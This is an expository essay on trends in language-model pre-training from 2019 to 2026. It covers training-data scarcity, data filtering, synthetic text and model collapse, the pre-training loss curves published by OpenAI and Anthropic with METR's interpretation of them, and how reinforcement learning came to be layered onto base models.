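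At small scale, better text has made a big difference. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of text from that of model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and other training settings) and one public text collection. They then trained models using combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections ranged from OpenWebText (pages linked from popular Reddit posts) to the heavily filtered Ultra-FineWeb.

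Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. With their largest compute budget, 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in text from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent. The sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and one for each text collection explained 88% of the variation in scores.

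That budget is about 50 million times smaller than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, and Patel and Han give good reasons to doubt that the ratio would hold at such a scale. A small model has little capacity, so learning from bad text leaves less room for good text, while a large model has room for both. Much model research has also gone into making huge training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, which does little for small runs.

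The grid also didn't test what happens when text is scarce. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs only about 5.8 billion tokens, and even the 2019 collection had about 9 billion. The twelvefold gain therefore measures the value of better text when text is plentiful.

When text is scarce, heavy filtering can make a model worse. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models of different sizes on the original sample and on each filtered version, with many passes over the text. Small models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the original. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the original than on any of the filtered versions. Adding documents with their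 words shuffled into random order also improved the larger models, presumably because words on the same subject still appeared together.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples and projected that the full 240 trillion tokens would start to work better than a standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times Grok 4's estimated compute, so filters will remain useful for years, but developers could loosen them gradually. Jha and colleagues found that training on unfiltered text once was better than training on strictly filtered text 32 times, and thought that a moderate filter with some repetition would probably beat both.

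Epoch left most web text out of its estimate of the stock of training text, so if large models can learn from much of what it excluded, the effective stock will grow with compute. Code can also help, since Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into scarce English text could double the effective number of tokens, even when the tests involved no code.

### Text written by models

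Developers make synthetic text in several ways. In rephrasing, a generator model rewrites an existing document, perhaps as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers. To make synthetic textbooks, developers give the generator a topic or an outline, and it writes the content. Models can also write problems to solve based on existing text. For NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), one model extracted facts from Wikipedia articles and then wrote questions about them. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a similar approach for mathematics that starts from ordinary pre-training documents.

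Rephrased text works best when mixed with ordinary text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With larger amounts of training text, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the gain may have come from cleaning up bad pages, which a filter could also have done.

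The gain is much smaller when the original text is scarce and the training on it is already well tuned. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, went back to 200 million tokens and had a generator rephrase every document up to 32 times. The benefit levelled off at the equivalent of having 1.48 times as much text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised it to 1.64 times, and inserting generated explanations between the parts of the original raised it to 1.80.

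It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the generator's own knowledge. The generator was a Llama model that had learned from trillions of tokens, so it could have added information missing from the 200 million. A leading developer short of text would have no better-informed model to use. However, Kang and colleagues found that generators with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that a rephraser's quality did not predict the quality of its output. If the generator's knowledge mattered most, better generators should have helped more.

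Open recipes now differ widely in how much synthetic text they use:

- Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee, drew on a mix of 20 trillion tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) puts the synthetic text generated for its training data at over 8 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text.
- Nemotron 3 Ultra also trained on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the mix for the first three quarters of training and 38% for the last. NVIDIA added further synthetic questions, legal texts and conversations.
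- MAI-Thinking-1 trained on 30 trillion tokens of human-made text. Microsoft (2026) chose to use no synthetic text in its pre-training.

The share of ordinary web text in training data has fallen even where no synthetic text replaced it. *The Base Model is Dead* (Singh, 2026), written by the head of pre-training at Arcee, puts that share at roughly 85% for GPT-3 and 15% for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which used more code and scientific material. In 2026 Microsoft could still assemble more human text than the other two models used in total, so a shortage can't be the only reason for using synthetic text.

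Developers also generate text to teach particular skills. In one test, NVIDIA trained an earlier version of a Nemotron model on a further 100 billion tokens, with generated questions and answers added. The score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while the average mathematics score hardly changed. The generator used training examples from public benchmarks as patterns, so the model may partly have learned the style of such questions.

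### Model collapse

The main objection to synthetic text is that errors could build up when models learn from other models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare information is especially vulnerable. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model generates a million documents, each with the same chance of containing it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does, in which case the fact will be missing from the next model's training data if that model learns only from those documents.

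Developers can avoid this by keeping the original text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) analyzed simple linear models mathematically. When each round of synthetic data replaced the previous data, the error grew without limit. When the synthetic data were added to all earlier data, including the real data, the error stayed below a fairly small constant. If all the data were synthetic, generating more made the error grow more slowly, but still without limit.

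Some theorists still argue that synthetic text does harm in any mixture unless its share shrinks to almost nothing, but *Position* (2025) disputes this. Experiments with language models so far favour the view that synthetic text can be mixed in without harm, at least if it is rephrased text. Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration from rephrased text, though they did see some of the predicted signs in mixtures with synthetic textbooks. Kim and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of real text and text generated by another model of the same size, and it did better than the model that generated the text.

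These experiments covered a single round of training on synthetic text, whereas collapse is supposed to develop over many. Developers may also collect synthetic text by accident as more of it appears on the web. They can keep their older archives, but they will need to check new pages. Singh says Microsoft filtered model-written material out of its web text.

### Magic's efficiency result

In September 2026 Magic, a company that builds coding models, announced a much larger gain, based on its own measurements. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic's training recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute of the leading openly released base models, and that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute.

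Magic tested the models on private code, recent research papers and solutions to unpublished mathematics problems. It measured loss per byte so that it could fairly compare models that use different tokens. It then fitted a scaling law to its own training runs to work out how much compute it would need to match each competitor. Its compute advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 48-fold on code and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning, but its advantage over Nemotron 3 Ultra on mathematical reasoning was only 15-fold. Another company, Fireworks, checked the competitors' scores.

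Part of Magic's advantage may come from choosing training text that favours software and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport. Its competitors may also have overtrained their models more heavily. Mohri and colleagues give a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter for DeepSeek V4. Training at that ratio uses far more compute than is needed to reach the same loss.

If the number of tokens per parameter stayed the same, a tenfold saving in compute would reduce the text needed for a given performance by a factor of only √10, or about 3. Magic attributes its result to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data selection, so it's unclear how much of the saving would remain for a developer who had run out of good text.

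### How long these methods could delay a shortage

If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the text needed for compute-optimal training grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. A method that divides the text needed by k therefore delays a shortage by log k / log 2.2 years.

| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Scale of the experiment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes instead of one | 3.7 times | Up to 8.7 billion parameters | 1.6 years |
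| Ensemble of five models | 3.75 times | 200 million tokens | 1.6 years |
| 32 rephrasings of each document | 1.48 times | 200 million tokens | 0.5 years |
| Documents extended with explanations | 1.80 times | 200 million tokens | 0.7 years |

Epoch's estimate already includes the delay from repetition, so repetition adds no further time. The other gains come on top of repetition, and Kim and colleagues found that rephrasing and ensembles work well together. Even if the gains from ensembles and extended documents multiplied perfectly and held at full scale, they would add only about two and a half years, and the ensembles would take an enormous amount of compute.

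Of these methods, repeating text a few times has the best evidence. Developers already use rephrasing on trillions of tokens, but the controlled evidence for it comes from much smaller models. Repetition and rephrasing both reduce the need for new human writing but don't increase the supply. Loosening filters and including more code increase the supply of usable training data, though the argument for dropping filters altogether depends on a long extrapolation.

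On this evidence, Patel's sceptic was right that such methods give one-time gains while the need for text keeps growing. Researchers may find more of these methods, as they did throughout 2025 and 2026, but they would have to keep finding them for pre-training to grow at its recent pace long after text ran short.

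## Laboratories' records of pre-training progress, 2022 to 2026

Experiments on small models can show how much a shortage of text would hurt, but not whether it had already hurt the leading developers. Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge that from released models, leaks and estimates of compute, because the companies kept their pre-training losses secret. Then OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of how well their base models had predicted text over the years.

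### Signs of a slowdown in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that the newest large models had fallen short of their developers' expectations. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3, and Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. The reports relied on unnamed sources and gave no training-loss figures, so readers couldn't tell whether pre-training had stopped working or a few runs had gone badly.

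OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its pre-training used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. It did worse on mathematics and programming than smaller models that had learned to reason through RL, and developers paid 30 times as much per input token for it as for GPT-4o. Less than two months after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API, and it did so in July.

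GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used far more than the one before. Epoch attributed this to the returns from scaling RL at the time. RL still accounted for so little of the training compute that OpenAI could increase it several times over, start from a smaller base model and still use less compute in total. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, because OpenAI would soon have much more hardware and, once RL took up a large share of the compute, could not expand it without using more overall.

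All of this could have meant that extra pre-training had stopped helping, or that it still helped but cost more than RL for the same improvement. The loss of GPT-4.5's base model would have been strong evidence for one or the other, but OpenAI did not publish it until late 2026.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mostly harness it. He wanted developers to base shared safety limits on models' losses, and he accepted that publishing them would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

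In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains that the chart's "log-perplexity" is the ordinary loss, calculated with natural logarithms and so measured in nats. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among.

OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Private code makes a good test because no model can have learned it from the web. Code is also much more predictable than ordinary prose, so the losses are low. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, lists a loss of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5.

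The difference of 0.028 corresponds to a small fall in perplexity, from 2.47 to 2.40, and a rise in the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 40.5% to 41.6%. Because the gain applies at every token, the probability the model assigns to a 100-token passage rises by a factor of e^(100 × 0.028), or about 16.

GPT-4.5 therefore predicted text better than other models of its time. oaoage gives it 137 points on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. The two models differed in more than pre-training, so the lower loss may not account for all ten points. Still, the scores support the second account, in which extra pre-training helped but was poor value for money in 2025.

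OpenAI's loss curve was almost flat for years, apart from GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. The loss then fell sharply by GPT-6.2, and further still in a model OpenAI had not released.

Flat stretches on this chart may reflect OpenAI reusing its base models, so they don't show that it tried and failed to improve them. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, an outside attempt to work out how the company's models are related, most of them are modifications of one another. The losses fit this guess, since oaoage gives both GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, a loss of 0.904. Releases that share the same base model, or nearly the same one, will have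 similar losses regardless of what a new pre-training run could have achieved. The chart also leaves out RL by design, which is why o3 is almost level with GPT-4o despite being far more capable.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

Two days later METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of the same data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. With t as the date in years and b as the breakpoint, the fit is:

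before b: loss = L + 0.022 × (b − t)

after b: loss = L − 0.156 × (t − b)

L is the loss at the breakpoint. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. From February to November 2026 it falls by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the first line's rate. The typical probability of the correct token rises by about 2% a year on the first line and about 17% on the second.

The acceleration is more striking because steady growth in compute should make the loss fall more slowly over time. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss approaches a floor, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by less than the one before. If the loss falls faster instead, either compute began to grow much faster or something else changed.

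The exact ratio is less certain than the bend itself. A fit of this kind must estimate a starting level, two slopes and a breakpoint from at most 13 points, and the second slope depends only on models from 2026. METR left the unreleased model out of the fit. Techkoll's later account of METR's work, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

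The horizontal axis shows when OpenAI released or evaluated each model, which may be long after pre-training ended, and does not show how much compute was used to train it. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would show directly whether the improvement came from larger runs or better training methods.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve. The author, Jared Kaplan, was the company's chief science officer and had led the 2020 scaling analysis that Chinchilla corrected. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in using it as a safety limit. According to oaoage's summary, loss doesn't measure the gains from RL, developers can change the number through their training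 recipe or the format of the test, and a limit on loss would push developers towards RL, which could be more dangerous.

Anthropic's loss curve begins with the first Claude model in 2023. It ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss and a capability score well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

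Each company tested its models on its own code, so these numbers don't show whose base models are better. The shapes of the curves are easier to compare, but only roughly, because one company's code may be harder to predict than the other's. According to Techkoll, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear than at OpenAI. This was partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

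That contrast matters to the argument about a data wall because both companies could draw on the same public web. If pre-training had stopped working in 2024 because the web had no more useful text, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off as well.

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025, had nearly the same loss, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140. The company's loss fell again with later models, although someone who saw only those three releases might have concluded that its pre-training had stalled too.

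### Why the loss began to fall faster

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's sudden improvement is that the company released a backlog of progress at once. The forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was widely known to have struggled for two years to scale up pre-training. Around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint, Brockman described a new model code-named Spud as two years of research producing results at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, added two years of ordinary research results and then used the hardware that had accumulated meanwhile.

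gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI could have completed another, larger run in between. gw doesn't claim that this is certain, but considers it the leading explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

Mowshowitz's reading of the chart adds some support, because GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scores about the same as GPT-4.5. Some of the 2026 fall therefore only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level the company had already reached, at great expense, in early 2025.

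METR's two lines together imply a fall of about 0.19 over the four years to November 2026, or 0.047 a year on average. If the backlog explanation is right and OpenAI was releasing stored-up progress, its models' loss should soon return to falling at roughly that average rate, which is about twice the rate before 2026 and less than a third of the rate since. If the pace has changed for good, the loss should keep falling by around 0.15 a year, at least until it gets close to the floor. The unreleased model's loss was still well below GPT-6.2's, so OpenAI still had unreleased gains in November, but one model is too little evidence to decide between the two explanations.

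Larger runs must have contributed to the fall in loss, since OpenAI had far more hardware in 2026 than in 2024, but they can hardly explain all of it. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the compute of GPT-4 and a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. At that rate, a fall of 0.117 would take more than four tenfold increases, or over 10,000 times the compute, whereas the compute of the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. The calculation is crude because GPT-4o's compute is unknown and GPT-4.5 may have used its compute inefficiently. But the gap is so large that a big error on either point would not change the conclusion.

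Anthropic has provided more direct evidence that progress doesn't depend on size alone. According to 机器之心, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If Anthropic built better base models than its own earlier ones with so little compute, it must have become much better at turning compute into lower loss.

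Better methods are therefore probably a large part of the explanation at both companies. They can involve changes to architecture, optimizers or training text, and Magic's announcement in September suggests that many small changes can add up to a tenfold efficiency gain or more. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes likewise thought that efficiency gains, rather than the amount of compute, were a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. This explanation overlaps with the backlog, because OpenAI could have accumulated better methods for two years before using them in a successful large run.

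It is harder to establish whether AI systems found many of those improvements. If they did, progress could keep accelerating as the systems get better, whereas a backlog of improvements can be released only once. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

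The blogger nostalgebraist, who wrote the 2022 post on Chinchilla, has given a reason to be cautious about crediting AI assistance for progress. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) compares OpenAI and Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Because the two changes look so similar, nostalgebraist suspects that both came from large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted later. The argument concerns benchmark scores and doesn't explain a fall in pre-training loss, but it shows that a company's progress in catching up can easily be mistaken for AI speeding up its own development.

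Comparing the two loss curves gives a rough way to separate the explanations. Both companies had access to better AI assistance and new hardware, which should have accelerated progress at both, but only OpenAI had lost two years of pre-training. A mild acceleration at Anthropic and a sharp one at OpenAI are consistent with a shared cause helping both companies while OpenAI was also catching up.

### Whether the test text misled

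The choice of test could also have distorted OpenAI's curve. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, worried that its shape was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code was small. A small sample adds less noise than one might expect, because every model was tested on the same text and unusually hard passages would raise all the losses together. The sample could still favour newer models if it happened to test a skill they have for some unrelated reason.

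Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Such a change can alter the loss by more than the differences on the chart. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.86 per token, and a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token now contains more text on average, so it is harder to predict. A model that predicts the code as well as before will have a loss of 0.86/0.95, or about 0.905, per token.

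The apparent loss would have risen by 0.045 with no change in ability, enough to hide two years of progress at METR's earlier rate. An uncorrected tokenizer change in 2024 could have made the first line too flat and exaggerated the contrast with 2026. It would not have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again in a way that lowered the apparent loss.

The mix of training text could also distort the results. Raschka expects some future pre-training gains to come from mundane choices such as how much code to include. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on more code, or on code more like its own, their loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on history or medicine. Anthropic's curve can't rule this out, because Anthropic also tested on code.

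Openly released models provide a partial check, since anyone can test them on any text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared their losses with their ECI scores and got similar results whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. So progress on code has not been misleading in general, though it might be for one company that changed its training text. OpenAI could settle this quickly by publishing the same 13 models' losses on several kinds of text, measured per byte to remove the effect of the tokenizer.

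### Why broader capability indices show no matching break

Neither of the two main indices, the ECI and the METR Capability Index (MCI), shows a break in February 2026. If OpenAI's base models began improving seven times faster that month, one might expect its finished models to improve faster too. METR used the MCI in its November review of AI systems' ability to do AI research.

The ECI accelerated earlier, while OpenAI's pre-training loss was almost flat. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. When the loss later began to improve faster, the index did not accelerate.

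GPT-4.5 scored 10 AECI points more than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. If every reduction of that size added 10 points, the fall in loss since February 2026 would have added about 40. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have gained only about 10 in the same nine months.

Techkoll describes an explanation that three METR researchers proposed on 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. Both indices let models use output tokens freely, so getting better at using them can raise a model's scores even when the base model's loss hardly changes. METR thinks the balance between these two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

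Under this hypothesis, scores rose in 2024 and 2025 because models used output tokens better, and better base models accounted for some of the rise in 2026. For the index to have stayed on the same trend line, gains from longer reasoning must have slowed at about the time progress in pre-training sped up. This is possible, since a company short of compute and researchers has to choose where to use them, but it would be a convenient coincidence. METR called the idea only a possible explanation and presented it in a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

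Ivanov's comparison supports the premise. Among open reasoning models with the same base-model loss, ECI scores rose over time about 52% as fast as they did among the best open models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress in the best open models therefore came from something other than lower pre-training loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

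Epoch AI also found that progress on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks, did not accelerate even when reasoning models arrived. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on such restricted conditions. The result fits the view that the 2024 acceleration depended on how many attempts and tools a test allowed, though a single benchmark is weak evidence.

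The indices could also be missing part of the improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When the best models solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, a better model can score only slightly higher. Anthropic's November model improved sharply in both loss and capability score, which suggests that large pre-training gains do carry over to the finished product.

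### Had pre-training stalled?

OpenAI's main models went almost three years with little improvement in their ability to predict code, so people who said in late 2024 that the gains from pre-training had levelled off were describing a real pause at the company. GPT-4.5 showed that a larger run still lowered the loss. Raschka's reading of the chart, that pre-training was never plateauing, is therefore fair for the method, but it overstates the progress of OpenAI's main models before 2026.

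OpenAI's pause ended, and Anthropic did not have one. A limit inherent in pre-training would have affected both companies and would have remained when OpenAI resumed large runs. The end of the pause also limits what we can conclude from RL's success in 2025. OpenAI's models improved quickly while its base models were hardly getting better, so RL could drive progress for a time without help from pre-training. But the pause was too short to show whether RL could have sustained that progress alone.

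The runs whose size is known never came close to a shortage of text, so the renewed progress doesn't show that developers have overcome one. A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, needs about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter and 41 trillion at 100, a small part of Epoch AI's estimated stock. Anthropic could therefore improve its models for years through better methods before the supply of text became the main constraint. Efficiency gains also delay any test of whether developers can overcome a shortage, because a company that can reach a lower loss with a smaller run has less reason to attempt one large enough to exhaust the web.

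## How reinforcement learning was added to pre-trained models

A company whose pre-training has stalled can still improve its models by training them differently afterwards. Language-model developers have done this since 2022, and each time they could have dropped the older method or built on it. Their choices matter for the dispute over RL. If new methods usually replace old ones, a better method than RL could make today's base models obsolete. But if developers usually add new methods to old ones, then even if sceptics are right that a further method is needed, it might be just one more training stage.

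### Human feedback on GPT-3

GPT-3 was a base model, so users who wanted it to follow an instruction had to write the request as a document for it to continue. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions directly. They began with instruction tuning, in which the model learned to imitate good responses that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, they used RL to train the first model to write responses that the second model scored highly. This procedure is called RL from human feedback (RLHF).

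Raters preferred the new model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT, instruction tuning and RL together took less than 2% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3.

RLHF still depended on pre-training. InstructGPT started from GPT-3's parameters, and RL made it worse at some standard reading and translation tests. The researchers limited this decline by mixing next-token prediction on ordinary text into the RL updates, so they used the pre-training method during RL as well as before it.

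ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach and often stated falsehoods with confidence. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder attributes this to next-token prediction, because a confident guess usually resembles the right answer more closely than an admission of ignorance does. But ChatGPT had also been trained with RLHF, which hadn't fixed the problem. A reward based on what raters like can favour an answer that only sounds right, which was one reason to try rewards that a program could verify.

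### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the company's announcement, compared o1 with GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems with one attempt at each. Taking its most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to 13.4%, still far below the 74.4% that the full o1 solved with one attempt.

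The jump from GPT-4o to o1 can't show what RL contributed by itself, because RL was not the only addition. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, OpenAI carefully curated the first examples of reasoning on which it trained o1, which took a long time. AI Futures Project likewise describes OpenAI's reasoning training as a combination of RL on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning on high-quality data.

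DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came closer to isolating the effect of RL in January 2025. Guo and colleagues trained the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base with RL alone to produce R1-Zero, using GRPO and simple rules that rewarded correct answers in the required format. They gave it no worked solutions to imitate. After more than 10,000 training steps, its score on the same competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem.

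Because the base model was fixed, better pre-training can't explain the gain. But pre-training may have already exposed the base model to some of this kind of reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in its pre-training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore brought back imitation when training DeepSeek-R1, the model it intended people to use. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, applied RL, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with more RL. Training on the readable examples lowered the competition score to 59.0%, the first round of RL raised it to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%, barely better than R1-Zero. General usefulness improved much more. On AlpacaEval, which compares responses to everyday requests,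 R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%.

DeepSeek also tried large-scale RL on a smaller base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 47.0% on the competition. The same base model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it to imitate R1's written reasoning. Copying a stronger model's solutions worked much better for the weaker model than discovering solutions through RL, but it required training the stronger model first.

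### GPT-4o against o3

The broadest comparison comes from Kaplan, who paired OpenAI's published losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 lists the figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted OpenAI's code about equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 was clearly the best predictor of the four but finished 12 points behind o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it will be able to do, but not the most.

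The index uses a statistical model to estimate both the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added many benchmarks of its own, most of them private. Epoch AI's public index shows much the same pattern, with about 143 for o1 and 147 for o3, compared with 128 for GPT-4 Turbo, the model that preceded GPT-4o. The public index is a useful check because a sceptical reader might distrust a company's private tests of its competitor's model, especially in an essay opposing that competitor's proposal. The two indices aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large on both. Epoch found that models without reasoning training improved by six points a year. At that rate, the 19-point gain from GPT-4 Turbo to o3 would have taken about three years, but o3 came only a year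 after GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version.

It would be wrong to credit all 22 points to RL, because several other things changed:

- Inference compute: o3 writes long reasoning before it answers, and GPT-4o does not.
- Imitation: OpenAI may have fine-tuned o3 on selected examples of reasoning, as it apparently did with o1.
- Tools: OpenAI trained o3 to search the web and run code while it reasons.
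- Newer text: OpenAI's documentation says that GPT-4o's knowledge ends in October 2023 and o3's in June 2024, so o3 must have learned from text that GPT-4o never saw.

GPT-4o had also been trained with RL, in the form of RLHF. For o3, OpenAI used RL on a much larger scale and for a different purpose, which it describes as "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, sensibly attributes "much of the gain" to RL.

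Inference compute is the hardest of these to separate from RL. Taking 64 answers from GPT-4o instead of one raised its AIME score by only four percentage points, so extra compute did little for a model that had not learned to use it. RL taught o1 and o3 to check their work and try another approach, which only helps if the model has room to write. Any division of the 22 points between RL and inference compute would therefore be somewhat arbitrary. The 6.5-point gain from o1 to o3 is better evidence for the value of further RL than the 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1, because o1 and o3 both reason at length.

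The gain was also uneven. Epoch AI warns that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have improved as quickly as mathematics and programming. On OpenAI's test of factual questions about people, o3 made false claims 33% of the time, about twice o1's rate. Vedder's statement that RL mostly eliminates such errors is therefore too strong for the models of 2025. The results better fit Raschka's more modest account, in which pre-training gives a model knowledge and later training helps the model access it. By that account, o3 could reason better than GPT-4o from a similar amount of knowledge.

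The table lacks a useful comparison because OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's reasoning training. If the gains from a better base model and from RL added up, that model would have scored about 159. A higher score would have meant that RL improves a better base model more, and a lower score that the two stages produce some of the same gains.

### Did o1, o3 and GPT-5 share a base model?

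In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who also wrote *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and that RL and other post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and Kourabi and Patel offer it as support for their own earlier prediction that RL would drive progress.

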